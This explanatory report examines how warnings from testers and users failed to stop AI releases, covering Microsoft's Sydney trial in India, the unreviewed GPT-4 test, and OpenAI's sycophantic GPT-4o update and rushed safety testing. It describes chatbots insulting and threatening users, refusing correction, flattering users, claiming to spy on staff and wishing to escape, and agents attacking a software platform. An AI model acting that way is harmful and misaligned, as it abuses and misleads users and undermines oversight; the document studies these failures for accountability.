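# Warnings from testers and early users that did not stop AI product releases

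## How AI products are approved for release, and where a warning can be lost

Before releasing an AI product, such as a chatbot, a driverless taxi or an update to either, a company collects evidence about how it behaves, and somebody decides whether to launch. In several well-known failures, someone had reported the problem, or a sign of it, before the launch went ahead. In November 2022 a user in India complained on a Microsoft support forum that a chatbot named Sydney had replied "you are irrelevant and doomed", as Fortune (2023) reported. The complaint was specific but got no further than a support desk, and in February 2023 Microsoft released a new Bing search engine with a chatbot of the same name. In April 2025 some expert testers at OpenAI remarked that an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, "felt" slightly off. This vague remark did reach the people deciding on the launch, but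 OpenAI released the update and began withdrawing it within days, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

A warning is a signal of a problem with a product. It is discounted if it existed before a decision to release the product or keep it running, but did not change that decision. The term includes warnings that a manager studied closely but thought too weak to stop a launch. A release decision is a choice by an identifiable person or body to launch, delay, limit or withdraw a product or update.

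### The evidence a company gathers

Testing usually begins with offline evaluation. Engineers run the model on a fixed set of prompts or scenarios, without live users, and score the output. In 2025 OpenAI's sets covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the company treated the scores as a proxy for how useful people would find the model. The development team sees these scores first. Whether a bad score can stop a launch depends on the company's rules. A blocking criterion is a test result or finding that, under those rules, stops a release until someone resolves it. OpenAI had such criteria for its safety evaluations, which mostly measured direct harm by malicious users. It also evaluated models for hallucination (confident false statements) and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to block releases.

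In red teaming, people deliberately try to make an AI system misbehave. Before the original launch of GPT-4o, OpenAI gave more than 100 outside testers several months' access to successive versions of the model. They spoke 45 languages between them and came from 29 countries, according to the company's account in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Red teamers report their findings to the company. A finding that meets a blocking criterion can delay a launch, but the company decides. In 2025, OpenAI's practice was to red-team its most capable models, called frontier models, and risky new kinds of product, which might not include a routine update.

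Next, employees use the candidate model for practical work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) places this stage between research in sealed-off computer environments and public release, with a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Reviewers can stop a model at that point, so there is a set time when problems employees find can affect the decision. OpenAI says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

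In expert testing, experienced staff use the candidate model and judge its behaviour, partly against written standards and partly by taste. OpenAI informally calls this a "vibe check". It is meant to catch problems that automated scores and user experiments miss. The people who decide on the launch hear the testers' verdict, but at OpenAI in April 2025 an unfavourable verdict did not block a launch by itself. After the GPT-4o episode, the company committed to blocking launches over qualitative signals even when the measurements look good.

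Some companies also try a product, or an early form of it, on the public in a few countries, and these trials don't always fit into the usual sequence of approvals. Microsoft told the reporter Louise Matsakis that it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using earlier models than the one behind the new Bing (Matsakis (2023), *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*). In such trials, users see the results first, followed by the people who answer their complaints, while the product team sees only what its analysts select. A complaint can stop a release only if someone with the authority to stop it acts on the complaint.

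In an A/B test, a company gives the new version to a randomly chosen group of live users and the old version to others, then compares measured outcomes. OpenAI ran its tests on a small number of users after a candidate had gone through the safety checks, and looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers, and patterns of use. The people deciding on release see totals, in which one user's alarming conversation appears as a single thumbs-down or not at all. A poor result is a reason to drop the candidate, but a good one counts in favour of launch even when the test doesn't measure the problem that worries a tester.

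The last step is a staged rollout, in which the company gradually gives more people access to the product and monitors the results. Microsoft, for example, first offered the new Bing to a limited set of users. Because the launch has already begun, whoever monitors it can slow, limit or reverse the release but can no longer prevent it. OpenAI started the April 2025 rollout on a Thursday and finished it the next day, which left little time to use early users' experience to protect later ones.

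### Who decides

Under OpenAI's published rules, the people who assess a risk can differ from the person who accepts it. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has an internal Safety Advisory Group review the evidence on the most serious risks and make a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then decides whether to go ahead and accepts any risk that remains after safeguards. Company leaders appoint the group's members and can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The board of directors can reverse the decision.

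Under the 2023 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, quoted by the blogger Zvi in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the advisory group was to review all reports and send them to leadership and the board at the same time. The 2025 version sends recommendations to leadership, gives a board committee "visibility into processes" and lets it require reports. This makes it harder for directors to come across a warning by chance, because they have to suspect a problem before they ask for a report.

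These rules also cover only a few dangers. The 2025 framework applies to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that speed up AI research, and it defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An abusive or flattering chatbot falls far below that threshold, so a warning about one goes through ordinary product review, which OpenAI called "less robust and formalized" than its review of the risks it formally tracks.

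Where a threshold does exist, a company can act quickly on a worrying result. In August 2026, after preliminary tests of a forthcoming model, Astra, OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the highest level of cyberattack capability the company defines. Before reaching a final judgement, it paused the work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had already decided what an inconclusive result would mean, so nobody had to argue that it deserved attention.

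The arrangements are still changing. OpenAI said in the same month that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In November 2026 it signed agreements with four independent evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which are to inspect unfinished models, training data and monitoring systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists access and public reporting among the terms, so more people outside the company will see test evidence, but it does not list a veto over releases.

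### Five steps from noticing to record

A warning has to pass through five steps to change a release and leave a record. Someone notices the problem, someone reports it, the report reaches the people who decide on the release, they weigh it against other evidence, and someone records the decision and the reasons for it.

First, a warning can be lost because nobody tests for the problem. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance and on models that mirror their users, but none of its pre-release evaluations tracked sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. This is partly why the offline scores for the April 2025 update looked good.

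People who notice a problem may keep quiet, and this loss is the hardest to document because an unreported worry leaves no written record. A possible example comes from California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026 after the company's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) attacked the software platform Hugging Face. The state alleged, among other things, that OpenAI had discouraged employees from speaking up about safety, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The allegation was new and untested in court, and the suit stems from events during testing, not from a product launch. OpenAI replied that the state appeared to be singling it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified.

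A warning can also fail to reach the person who decides on a release. The customer service representative who answered on the Microsoft forum wrote that she was not sure she understood the post. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Microsoft's web services, later said there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type", then acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases, as Matsakis reported. Formal channels help to a limited extent. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists support tickets and employee escalation among the ways the company may learn of a safety incident, but the person who reads a ticket still has to recognise what it describes.

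At the fourth step, the person deciding on the release has received the warning but finds other evidence stronger. OpenAI's leaders weighed a few testers' impressions against favourable scores and user ratings, and went with the ratings. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, put the number of signals to check before such a release in the hundreds. It added that odd models are common during development and that relying on qualitative judgement "feels risky". Decision-makers have to weigh a tester's unease against all these signals, and often the tester cannot say exactly what is wrong.

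The last point at which a warning can be lost comes after the decision to release. OpenAI expected the April update to be subtle, so it did not announce it proactively, and it later conceded that its release notes included too little about the changes. Users who noticed strange behaviour had little to compare it with. OpenAI has since set a stricter standard for the most serious risks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* requires the company to record why a remaining risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would no longer hold. Anyone who raises a later warning can then point to a condition that has changed.

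### Judging a particular case

The existence of a warning is little help in judging whether a company should have acted on it. Five questions are more useful, though their answers often support different conclusions.

1. How specific was the warning? The forum complaint quoted the chatbot's own words, among them "You cannot feedback me anything", which the software developer Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, reproduced. An engineer could have tried to provoke the same behaviour. "Slightly off" gives an engineer much less to go on.
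2. Did it reach the decider? Proof that a company received a message does not show that the person who approved the launch saw it.
3. What stood against it? Favourable test results are evidence, and so is a history of similar worries that came to nothing. A launch date or a competitor's product is a pressure of another kind, and it tells the decider nothing about whether the warning is true.
4. What was decided? Between launching unchanged and cancelling lie delay, a smaller release and added safeguards.
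5. Did the failure that the warning described then occur? A product can fail in a way that nobody predicted, and an earlier complaint about something else then looks wiser than it was. At OpenAI some testers worried more about the update's tone and style than about sycophancy, so their warning matched the later failure only in part.

The second and fourth answers also distinguish four situations that press accounts of AI failures, and companies themselves, tend to treat as one. For example, OpenAI wrote of the GPT-4o update, "We didn't catch this before launch", which sounds as if nobody knew. A few paragraphs later, it described the testers' doubts and the decision to launch despite them.

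If nobody knew about a problem, the fault, if there was one, lies in the testing, and the remedy is more or different tests. Better tests would change little if someone knew but the decider did not, because the company already had the information and failed to pass it on. By Parakhin's account, this is what happened with Sydney. Matsakis was willing to forgive executives for missing a few forum posts, but argued that they should have known anyway that chatbots tend to misbehave. In 2016, Microsoft had taken one of its own offline in under 24 hours after it began using racist language. On that view, a decider can have had enough warning without knowing about a particular complaint.

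The problem is different when decision-makers know about a warning and judge the risk acceptable. By OpenAI's own account, this happened with the GPT-4o launch. The judgement may have been reasonable given the evidence at the time, even if it turned out badly. Outsiders can assess it only with some record of what the decision-makers saw and how they weighed it, and companies seldom publish one.

In the last of the four situations, the decision-maker acts on a warning but does too little. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that researchers, policy experts and engineers had studied the potential harms of the technology behind the new Bing and worked on ways to reduce them before release. If so, Microsoft responded to the general risk that a chatbot would misbehave, but its measures proved too weak, and it missed the specific complaint from India. The launch then fits two of the four situations,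 one for each warning.

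## User complaints from Microsoft's Sydney trial in India

Microsoft had been testing Sydney on the public for about two years when a user in India complained about the chatbot. Warren's *Microsoft has been secretly testing its Bing chatbot ‘Sydney’ for years* traces the project back to 2017, when the company began adding simple bots to the Bing search engine. Microsoft later dropped the idea of separate bots for individual websites and built a single one, codenamed Sydney, to answer general questions. From late 2020, Sydney replied to some Bing users in a chat window much like the one Microsoft launched in 2023, with a notice that the bot was experimental. People in India and China came across it in the first half of 2021. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive who later said there had been no complaints, named India and Indonesia as the main markets.

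### The thread of 23 November 2022

On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user named Deepa Gupta started a thread headed "this AI chatbot 'Sidney' is misbehaving". Gupta posted it on Microsoft Answers, the company's official community and feedback site, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* (2023). Gupta wrote that the chatbot "became rude" after a comparison with a robot named Sophia, according to Mollman's *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (2023). Its replies then kept returning to an imaginary battle between Sophia and its own creator.

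When Gupta asked to speak to the chatbot's creator, it said the creator was busy with a secret mission. Gupta threatened to report the chatbot, and it replied that nobody would listen. It called Gupta's plan to share screenshots "futile". When Gupta asked how to give feedback on its performance, its answer included the words "I am perfect and superior", according to Bloomberg.

Another person wrote that the bot "either needs to be removed or fixed completely", as Matsakis found. On 5 December, someone else described an argument with the chatbot about who owned Twitter. Elon Musk had bought the company in October, but the chatbot insisted that Parag Agrawal was still its chief executive and accused the user of spreading disinformation, according to Al-Sibai (2023), in *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago*. The complaints on Microsoft's own website therefore described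 two faults, abuse and a refusal to accept correction.

The only known reply from Microsoft came from the customer service representative, who was unsure that she understood the post and asked Gupta whether it was about "a Bing issue". Her question suggests that nobody had told the forum's staff about the trial, since someone who had heard of Sydney would have known which team to send the post to. Press accounts of the thread mention no reply from an engineer or anyone else who worked on Bing.

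Neither Mollman nor Al-Sibai could confirm that the transcripts were genuine, and Microsoft did not comment when Mollman asked about Gupta's conversation. But the date is good evidence that they are genuine, because a hoaxer in November 2022 would have had to know an obscure codename and guess how a product released more than two months later would behave.

Windows Central noted that Gupta grew more aggressive, swore at the chatbot and threatened to expose it. A support worker who didn't know about the coming launch might therefore have set the complaint aside, concluding that a frustrated user had provoked an experimental chatbot. The forum is no longer online, but an archived copy of the thread remains, as Willison noted in July 2025.

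### From the launch to the conversation limits

Microsoft announced the new Bing on 7 February 2023, 76 days after Gupta's post and 64 days after the complaint about Twitter. According to Warren's sources, it had planned the event for late February but brought it forward to counter Google's chatbot Bard. People on a waiting list began getting access the same day.

Errors of fact attracted attention first. In Microsoft's own demonstration, the chatbot invented financial figures while comparing companies, and Willison asked whether anybody had checked the examples beforehand. Hostile exchanges soon followed. By 14 February, users were sharing a screenshot in which someone had asked when the new *Avatar* film was showing in Blackpool, England. Fortune (2023) reported that the chatbot said the film was not out yet because its release date was 16 December 2022, even though that date had passed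 two months earlier.

On 16 February the New York Times published a column by technology writer Kevin Roose about a two-hour conversation in which the chatbot declared its love for him. The next day Microsoft limited users to five turns a session and 50 a day. A turn was one message from the user and one reply. The company soon raised the limits to six turns a session and 60 a day, and eventually allowed 30 a session.

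The Indian complaints drew public attention only after all this. On Sunday 19 February Parakhin wrote on Twitter that Sydney had run in several markets for a year "with no one complaining". The next day Ben Schmidt, a vice president at the data-mapping company Nomic, posted on Mastodon a link to Gupta's thread. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus publicised it on the Tuesday. He wrote in *What did they know, and when did they know it?* (2023) that he had first thought it was a hoax. The thread had been on a public Microsoft site for almost three months before outsiders connected it with the new product.

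### The November and February behaviour compared

Much of what users met in February had a counterpart in the trial, but some of it did not.

| Behaviour | Trial, November and December 2022 | Public preview, February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Hostility to people who might expose it | Insulted Gupta for planning to report it and share screenshots | Told a user who turned out to be a journalist that it felt "betrayed and angry"; threatened a man who had published its hidden instructions |
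| Refusal to accept correction | Maintained that Agrawal still ran Twitter and accused the user of disinformation | Maintained that the year was still 2022 and the *Avatar* film was unreleased |
| Invented stories about its makers | Described its creator's secret mission against Sophia | Claimed to have spied on Microsoft employees through their webcams |
| Grand claims about itself | Called itself "perfect and superior" and wrote of a need to "transcend" | Told Roose that it wanted to escape the search engine |
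| Declarations of love | None in press accounts of the thread | Told Roose that it loved him and that he was not happily married |

The closest matches are in the first two rows. In both the Twitter argument and the *Avatar* argument, the chatbot gives an out-of-date answer, the user corrects it, and the chatbot treats the correction as the error. An engineer who read the December post and repeated the experiment with any recent news would have had a fair chance of finding the fault before the launch.

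Gupta's chatbot was insulting and grandiose, but the press accounts of the thread describe no threats or declarations of love, and nothing like the conversation that put Sydney on the front page of the New York Times. Windows Central wrote that everything in the thread was "exactly what happened" in February. This is roughly true, but it doesn't mean the thread predicted everything that happened that month. It showed that the chatbot could become hostile to users, but nobody could have learned from the forum how far it would go.

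### Why long conversations made the behaviour worse

In a blog post on 21 February, Jordi Ribas, Microsoft's head of search and AI, gave the company's explanation that very long chat sessions could "confuse the underlying chat model" and lead to answers that were less accurate or in a tone Microsoft had not intended. Parakhin described the mechanism in more detail on Twitter.

A language model writes a reply by predicting what text is likely to follow the text so far. In a chat, that text includes the company's instructions, any search results and all earlier messages, labelled by sender. At the start of a session, the model has little to work from except a question, so the most likely continuation is a helpful answer. After ten turns of quarrelling, most of the recent text is a quarrel, which Parakhin said makes more of the same likely: "Someone is arguing, most likely it will continue."

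He also said that over many turns the model could lose track of who had said what and begin predicting the user's next message instead of writing its own reply. If the user had been rude, the prediction was rude as well. Fortune (2023) reported on 17 February that Microsoft was considering ending conversations before the chatbot reached this state and began responding to the user's tone. Starting a new conversation solved the problem because it removed the earlier messages from the text the model used for its predictions.

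This explains much of the November conversation, in which Gupta's and the chatbot's messages both grew angrier, but less of the *Avatar* exchange, which began to go wrong when the chatbot incorrectly answered an ordinary question about cinema times. Further turns then let the argument escalate. A limit on turns shortens such arguments but doesn't prevent the mistakes that start them.

Short test sessions would miss most of this behaviour. Parakhin said that most users stopped after one to three turns, and that his team had only recently discovered how the chatbot's behaviour drifted in longer conversations. Testers who imitate typical use also stop early. If, for illustration, one session in a hundred goes past ten turns and one in ten of those becomes hostile, someone who reads 500 randomly chosen sessions has only about a 40 per cent chance of finding a hostile one. A million public sessions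 would produce about a thousand hostile conversations, and a screenshot of any one of them could make the news.

Roose, an experienced reviewer, wrote after his first round of testing that the new Bing had replaced Google as his favourite search engine. He changed his mind only after using it in a different way. A week later, after a long conversation with the chatbot, he was "deeply unsettled, even frightened" (Roose, 2023, *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*).

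Besides casual use, Microsoft tested the model with red teams, which tried to obtain things like bomb-making instructions, and set the model to attack itself automatically. But Parakhin said the automated attacker was "very nice by default" and less creative than real users. Such an attacker would seldom start the kind of quarrel that made Sydney hostile. The team had concentrated on accuracy, security and what Microsoft calls responsible AI issues, Parakhin said, and this "angle of attack" had come as "a genuine surprise", according to tweets collected in the comments under *Bing chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong.

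Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, went further, telling Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That seems too strong, since a tester told to argue with the chatbot for an hour could have discovered them. Even if Scott was right about labs, Microsoft had also run a trial with real users, one of whom had written down what happened.

The remedy, a limit on the number of turns in a conversation, was also simple enough to have been available at the launch. Parakhin called it "not the best way — just the fastest". Many users said that the restricted chatbot was useless, and 94 per cent of the 64 people who answered a poll by Parakhin wanted longer conversations. With a five-turn limit from the first day, Microsoft could still have launched on 7 February, though with a duller product to compete with Bard.

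### Microsoft's account of the trial

After reporters found the thread, Microsoft gave them much the same statement. Caitlin Roulston, its director of communications, told Warren that Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature "based on earlier models", which the company had begun testing in India in late 2020. She said the lessons from that testing had helped inform its work on the new Bing, and that it was still tuning its techniques and working on more advanced models to take account of feedback. In the version it gave Bloomberg and Al-Sibai, Microsoft did not mention India and said testing had begun "more than a year ago". A spokesperson also told Matsakis that past lessons had helped shape the company's responsible AI principles, and that its engineering, research and policy teams were now putting them into practice.

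Bloomberg also reported that Microsoft had spent months tuning its models to fix aggressive responses that went back to November and that users had posted on the company's forum. If this is right, the complaints reached people who could change the product and who tried to fix it before the launch. But the spokesperson's statement, as Bloomberg quoted it, refers to tuning only in general terms and does not mention the forum. Bloomberg may have had more from Microsoft than it printed, or it may have combined two separate facts, that the company had been tuning its models and that the complaints were old.

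The chatbot's behaviour in February makes it unlikely that Microsoft had spent months working on this fault. It was again insulting people who threatened to expose it and refusing to be corrected about recent events. When this became public, Microsoft had no milder remedy ready and imposed a blunt limit on chats ten days after the launch. Most importantly, Parakhin ran the division responsible for Bing, and he could hardly have believed that there were no complaints if his own engineers had spent the winter working through them. His later admission that his team had missed some also suggests that nobody had been working on them.

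The more modest claim that the trial informed the new Bing in some way is easier to believe. A company that runs a chatbot for two years learns how people phrase questions, how often they come back and what the service costs to run. But Microsoft has not published what it learned in India and, as Matsakis pointed out, did not disclose the trial at the launch.

Several writers judged Microsoft more harshly at the time. Marcus asked whether "The Responsible AI Company" had known about the problem in November and carried on regardless, and the technology site gHacks headed its report *Microsoft knew that AI would go crazy months ago* (2023). "Knew" is too strong. A support worker had read a post that she did not understand, which does not amount to the company knowing that its product was abusive. Windows Central suggested that Microsoft was either ignorant of its own chatbot's behaviour or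 negligent in releasing it. Both could be true, since a company that neglects to read its complaints may not know how its product behaves.

Nobody would have noticed the problem from the overall figures either. After a week of the preview, which had testers in more than 169 countries, Microsoft reported 77 per cent approval from users, according to Bloomberg. Most people were having short, useful conversations while a few were having alarming ones.

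### Which model the Indian users had

The importance of the complaint depends partly on which model Gupta was talking to. If it was an old model that Microsoft was about to replace, the company could reasonably have expected the fault to disappear with it. But if it was an early version of the model behind the new Bing, the complaint described the product Microsoft was preparing to launch.

Microsoft's reference to "earlier models" suggests that the complaints concerned an older model than the one released to the public. But the phrase describes a feature that Microsoft began testing in late 2020, and the company did not say which model was running two years later. Parakhin wrote that Sydney had changed through "gradual iterations". The first version used Turing-Megatron, a language model Microsoft had developed with the chip maker Nvidia, and the public version used OpenAI's best model at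 the time. He did not say when the model changed.

Warren reported that OpenAI shared its next-generation model with Microsoft in the summer of 2022, and that Microsoft combined it with Bing's search results in a system called Prometheus. People familiar with the work told him that Sydney had "far less personality" until late that year. He tentatively linked the rude replies in the November thread to the testing of Prometheus, using the word "apparently". Digital Trends (2023) repeated an account that Microsoft tested Bing Chat in India and Indonesia sometime between November and January. These accounts would fit a new phase of the old trial, with a new model under the same codename.

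Stronger evidence came in 2026. In April, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the New Yorker that Microsoft had quietly tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. Their investigation drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. The following month Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company (Mendocino Voice, 2026). She told the jury that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before its joint safety board with OpenAI had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She added that the model itself had not presented a huge risk.

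Accounts differ on the model's name. In one summary of the New Yorker article, *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, Microsoft released "an early ChatGPT version" in India. That is probably loose wording, since Campbell, who had worked at OpenAI, and the New Yorker's reporters all referred to GPT-4, as quoted in the press.

The writer Gwern, commenting on LessWrong soon after the launch, proposed that Sydney behaved so differently from ChatGPT because Microsoft had put GPT-4 into its existing chatbot project in place of Turing-Megatron. In Gwern's theory, Microsoft had hurriedly trained the model on sample dialogues and skipped reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to give better ones. OpenAI had advised Microsoft to go slowly and train the model more. A later account of Microsoft's safety work describes training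 with human feedback but does not make clear whether this happened before or after the launch, so that part of the theory remains unresolved.

Campbell's testimony and the New Yorker's reporting, which there is little reason to doubt, show that Microsoft tested a version of GPT-4 on Indian users in 2022. OpenAI shared its new model only in the summer, so the test must have taken place in the second half of the year. Gupta wrote in late November and was therefore probably talking to a version of GPT-4. This is not certain, because nobody has published a log that ties the conversation to a model, and Microsoft could have been using more than one. By Parakhin's account, even the finished Bing passed some of its work to a model that needed less computing capacity.

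Whichever model it was, no public document shows that the complaint reached the people who approved the launch. The last person known to have handled it before February was the representative who asked whether it was about Bing.

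## Safety reviews that were skipped or fitted to a launch date

The Indian users who complained about Sydney had probably used an early version of GPT-4 before its safety review. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board for such reviews, but Microsoft began the test in India without its approval. OpenAI did review GPT-4o before launching it in May 2024, but some of its staff complained that the launch date had left them too little time.

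### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft (2023) described the board in a statement for the UK AI Safety Summit. The two companies set up its processes in 2021, before any regulation required them to. They agreed on capability thresholds at which a model needs a review before its first release or its use in a product. For each review, staff document how they looked for risks, measured them and tried to reduce them, and they can include results from red teaming and outside evaluators. By October 2023, the board had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4.

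In describing the board, Microsoft did not say what the thresholds were or whether the board could refuse or delay a release, so an unfavourable finding would not necessarily have blocked one. Even when the board approves a model in the joint review, Microsoft separately checks its own finished product to decide whether it is ready. At that stage it can add safeguards and measure their effect. Difficult questions go to its Responsible AI Council, which Brad Smith and Kevin Scott co-chaired.

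People can also disagree about when a review is required. A product team that gives a new model to a few users in one country may regard this as an experiment and expect a review only before the "real" launch. But those users are members of the public, and in India they did not know they were using an unreleased model.

### GPT-4 in India without the board's approval

The missing approval became public in June 2024, about a year and a half after the test. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tried the new model on Bing users in India without the board's approval. He was repeating what others had told him (Roose, 2024).

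Outsiders may have heard so late partly because OpenAI's standard exit papers required departing employees not to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although his equity was worth about $1.7 million. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's equity and would remove the clause.

Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw at first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, he said that further research had turned up "a small flight" (a trial release to a limited group of users) on Bing in which some results came from an early form of GPT-4. He added that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand but had approved them later. The first version of the article, which NZ Herald republished, has only the denial.

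The reversal is strong evidence because Microsoft would have preferred to deny what it admitted. It also suggests that the company had no easily available record of which model it had given its Indian users, since its spokesman needed more research to find out.

In his first statement, Shaw also said that "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved the first release of GPT-4 technology in early 2023, although Microsoft had dated the board's processes to 2021. The companies may have started with an informal procedure and created the board later. If so, the rule that Microsoft broke in 2022 may have been less firmly established than the board's name suggests. Shaw did not offer this as a defence when he conceded that the review had not taken place.

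Kokotajlo also said that the board learned of the Indian test from a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release. If this is right, warnings much like Deepa Gupta's reached a body responsible for safety, and that body, rather than a support desk, failed to act on them. Roose wrote that Microsoft had confirmed Kokotajlo's allegations, but the statements he quoted from Shaw covered only the model and the missing review. The claim about the board's inaction is therefore second-hand, and nobody has published the reports or shown that they included Gupta's post.

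It is less certain what OpenAI's directors knew. In May 2024 Helen Toner, who had left the board the previous November, said on a podcast that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had more than once given directors inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. An April 2026 New Yorker article gave a specific example, which Zvi quoted in *OpenAI #16*. After a board meeting, an employee took the director Tasha McCauley aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine that it "was kind of completely ignored".

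Ronan Farrow, one of the article's two writers, described a related episode from late 2022, in which Altman allegedly told the directors that a safety panel had approved the features of a forthcoming model. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* reports that Toner asked for the documents and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial features. OpenAI has contested this picture of Altman. Its lead counsel rejected the allegations when an earlier report described the Indian test and Altman's silence about it, according to Windows Central.

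Madhyamam also reported that OpenAI had advised against the Indian test, but the other accounts do not mention this. The claim is hard to reconcile with the same article's statement that OpenAI's leaders did not know about the test at the time. The article also dated Microsoft's admission to 2026 instead of 2024. Madhyamam may have confused the supposed advice with OpenAI's later warning about the launch of the new Bing.

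### The testimony of May 2026

Some of these claims came before a jury in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk's lawyers called Rosie Campbell, who testified about why the unreviewed test in India mattered. According to TechCrunch, she said the model itself posed no huge risk, but OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", with safety processes that people followed reliably. OpenAI's lawyers got her to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", Musk's rival AI company had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI. That did not undermine her account of the India test, which matches what Microsoft had already admitted.

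The jury watched parts of McCauley's video deposition on the same day. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, according to Piedmont Exedra. In press accounts of the deposition, she spoke about Altman's candour in general and the board's difficulty overseeing the company. Her testimony supports the New Yorker's account of directors who lacked information, but the story of the employee who asked about "the breach" still depends on the magazine's reporting.

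The jury heard about another attempt to avoid the board. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said in a sworn deposition that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the board's review. She answered "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth, according to *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Dupré, 2026). Musk's lawyer Steven Molo made a similar claim about GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4.

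Molo asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to assume that this claim was true. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, and he was giving an opinion about governance, not evidence of what had happened. But his argument resembles Campbell's. A safety review is meant to find out how risky a model is, so a team that skips it because it thinks the risk is low is assuming what the review was supposed to test. If the team is right, it will also find the next review easier to skip, and the next model may be more dangerous.

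There is a reasonable defense of skipping the review. The Indian trial was small, the board approved it afterwards, and a full review of every experiment would slow down work that mostly does no harm. An earlier review might not have caught Sydney's hostility either. The chatbot insulted users even though, by Shaw's account, reviewers had approved the GPT-4 technology in the new Bing before its launch in February 2023. Microsoft also said that, before the public preview, it had asked some testers to use the chatbot as ordinary people would, without trying to attack it.

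The review would also have been useful because the board would have known the trial was under way and could have asked to see the complaints. If Kokotajlo is right, the board learned of the trial only from reports of strange behaviour.

### OpenAI's advice to slow down

In June 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had advised Microsoft to move more slowly in adding its model to Bing. OpenAI had warned of "inaccurate or bizarre" responses, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*. In one respect this was a better warning than a forum post, because it came from the model's developers and went to the company about to launch it. It was also fairly accurate, as the new Bing soon gave false figures and hostile replies.

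Microsoft could still launch without OpenAI's agreement. The company that puts a model into a product decides when that product is ready, though the supplier can tell it what it knows about the model's faults. To block a launch, the supplier needs a contractual right to withhold the model or a joint board with the power to refuse. Microsoft's public description of the DSB mentions no such power.

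OpenAI also had commercial reasons not to press the point. Microsoft was its customer, supplied its computing power and invested $10 billion in it in 2023, so refusing Microsoft was much harder than advising it. Microsoft was also in a hurry to present the new Bing before Google could establish Bard.

The advice is hard to reconcile with the approval Shaw described. If the body that approved the launch was joint, like the DSB, OpenAI's own staff helped approve a product that OpenAI had advised Microsoft to delay. Perhaps the advice came from different staff, or the reviewers were looking for dangerous capabilities and did not consider bizarre answers a reason to refuse. Microsoft did list "model capability discovery" as part of the board's work.

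Digital Trends wrote that Microsoft "seems to have ignored" the warning. The launch alone does not show this, since Microsoft may have considered the advice and decided that a preview for people on a waiting list was cautious enough.

### The testing of GPT-4o before May 2024

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July the Washington Post reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that the company's leaders had set the launch date and that safety staff had felt pressure to rush their tests to meet it. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. The tests covered the catastrophic risks in OpenAI's new Preparedness Framework and took one week. The company had invited employees to a launch party before this testing began.

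OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" on safety, though it recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the team responsible for the tests said a week had been enough to complete them, but admitted that the timing was tight and that the company was rethinking its approach. OpenAI also had a fallback plan to release an earlier version of the model if the final one caused concern.

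The complaint about a single week of testing can be true even though more than 100 outside red teamers had access to versions of GPT-4o for several months. Red teamers can start on an unfinished model, but the Preparedness tests had to measure something close to the public version. They therefore came near the end, when any delay in finishing the model left less time to test it.

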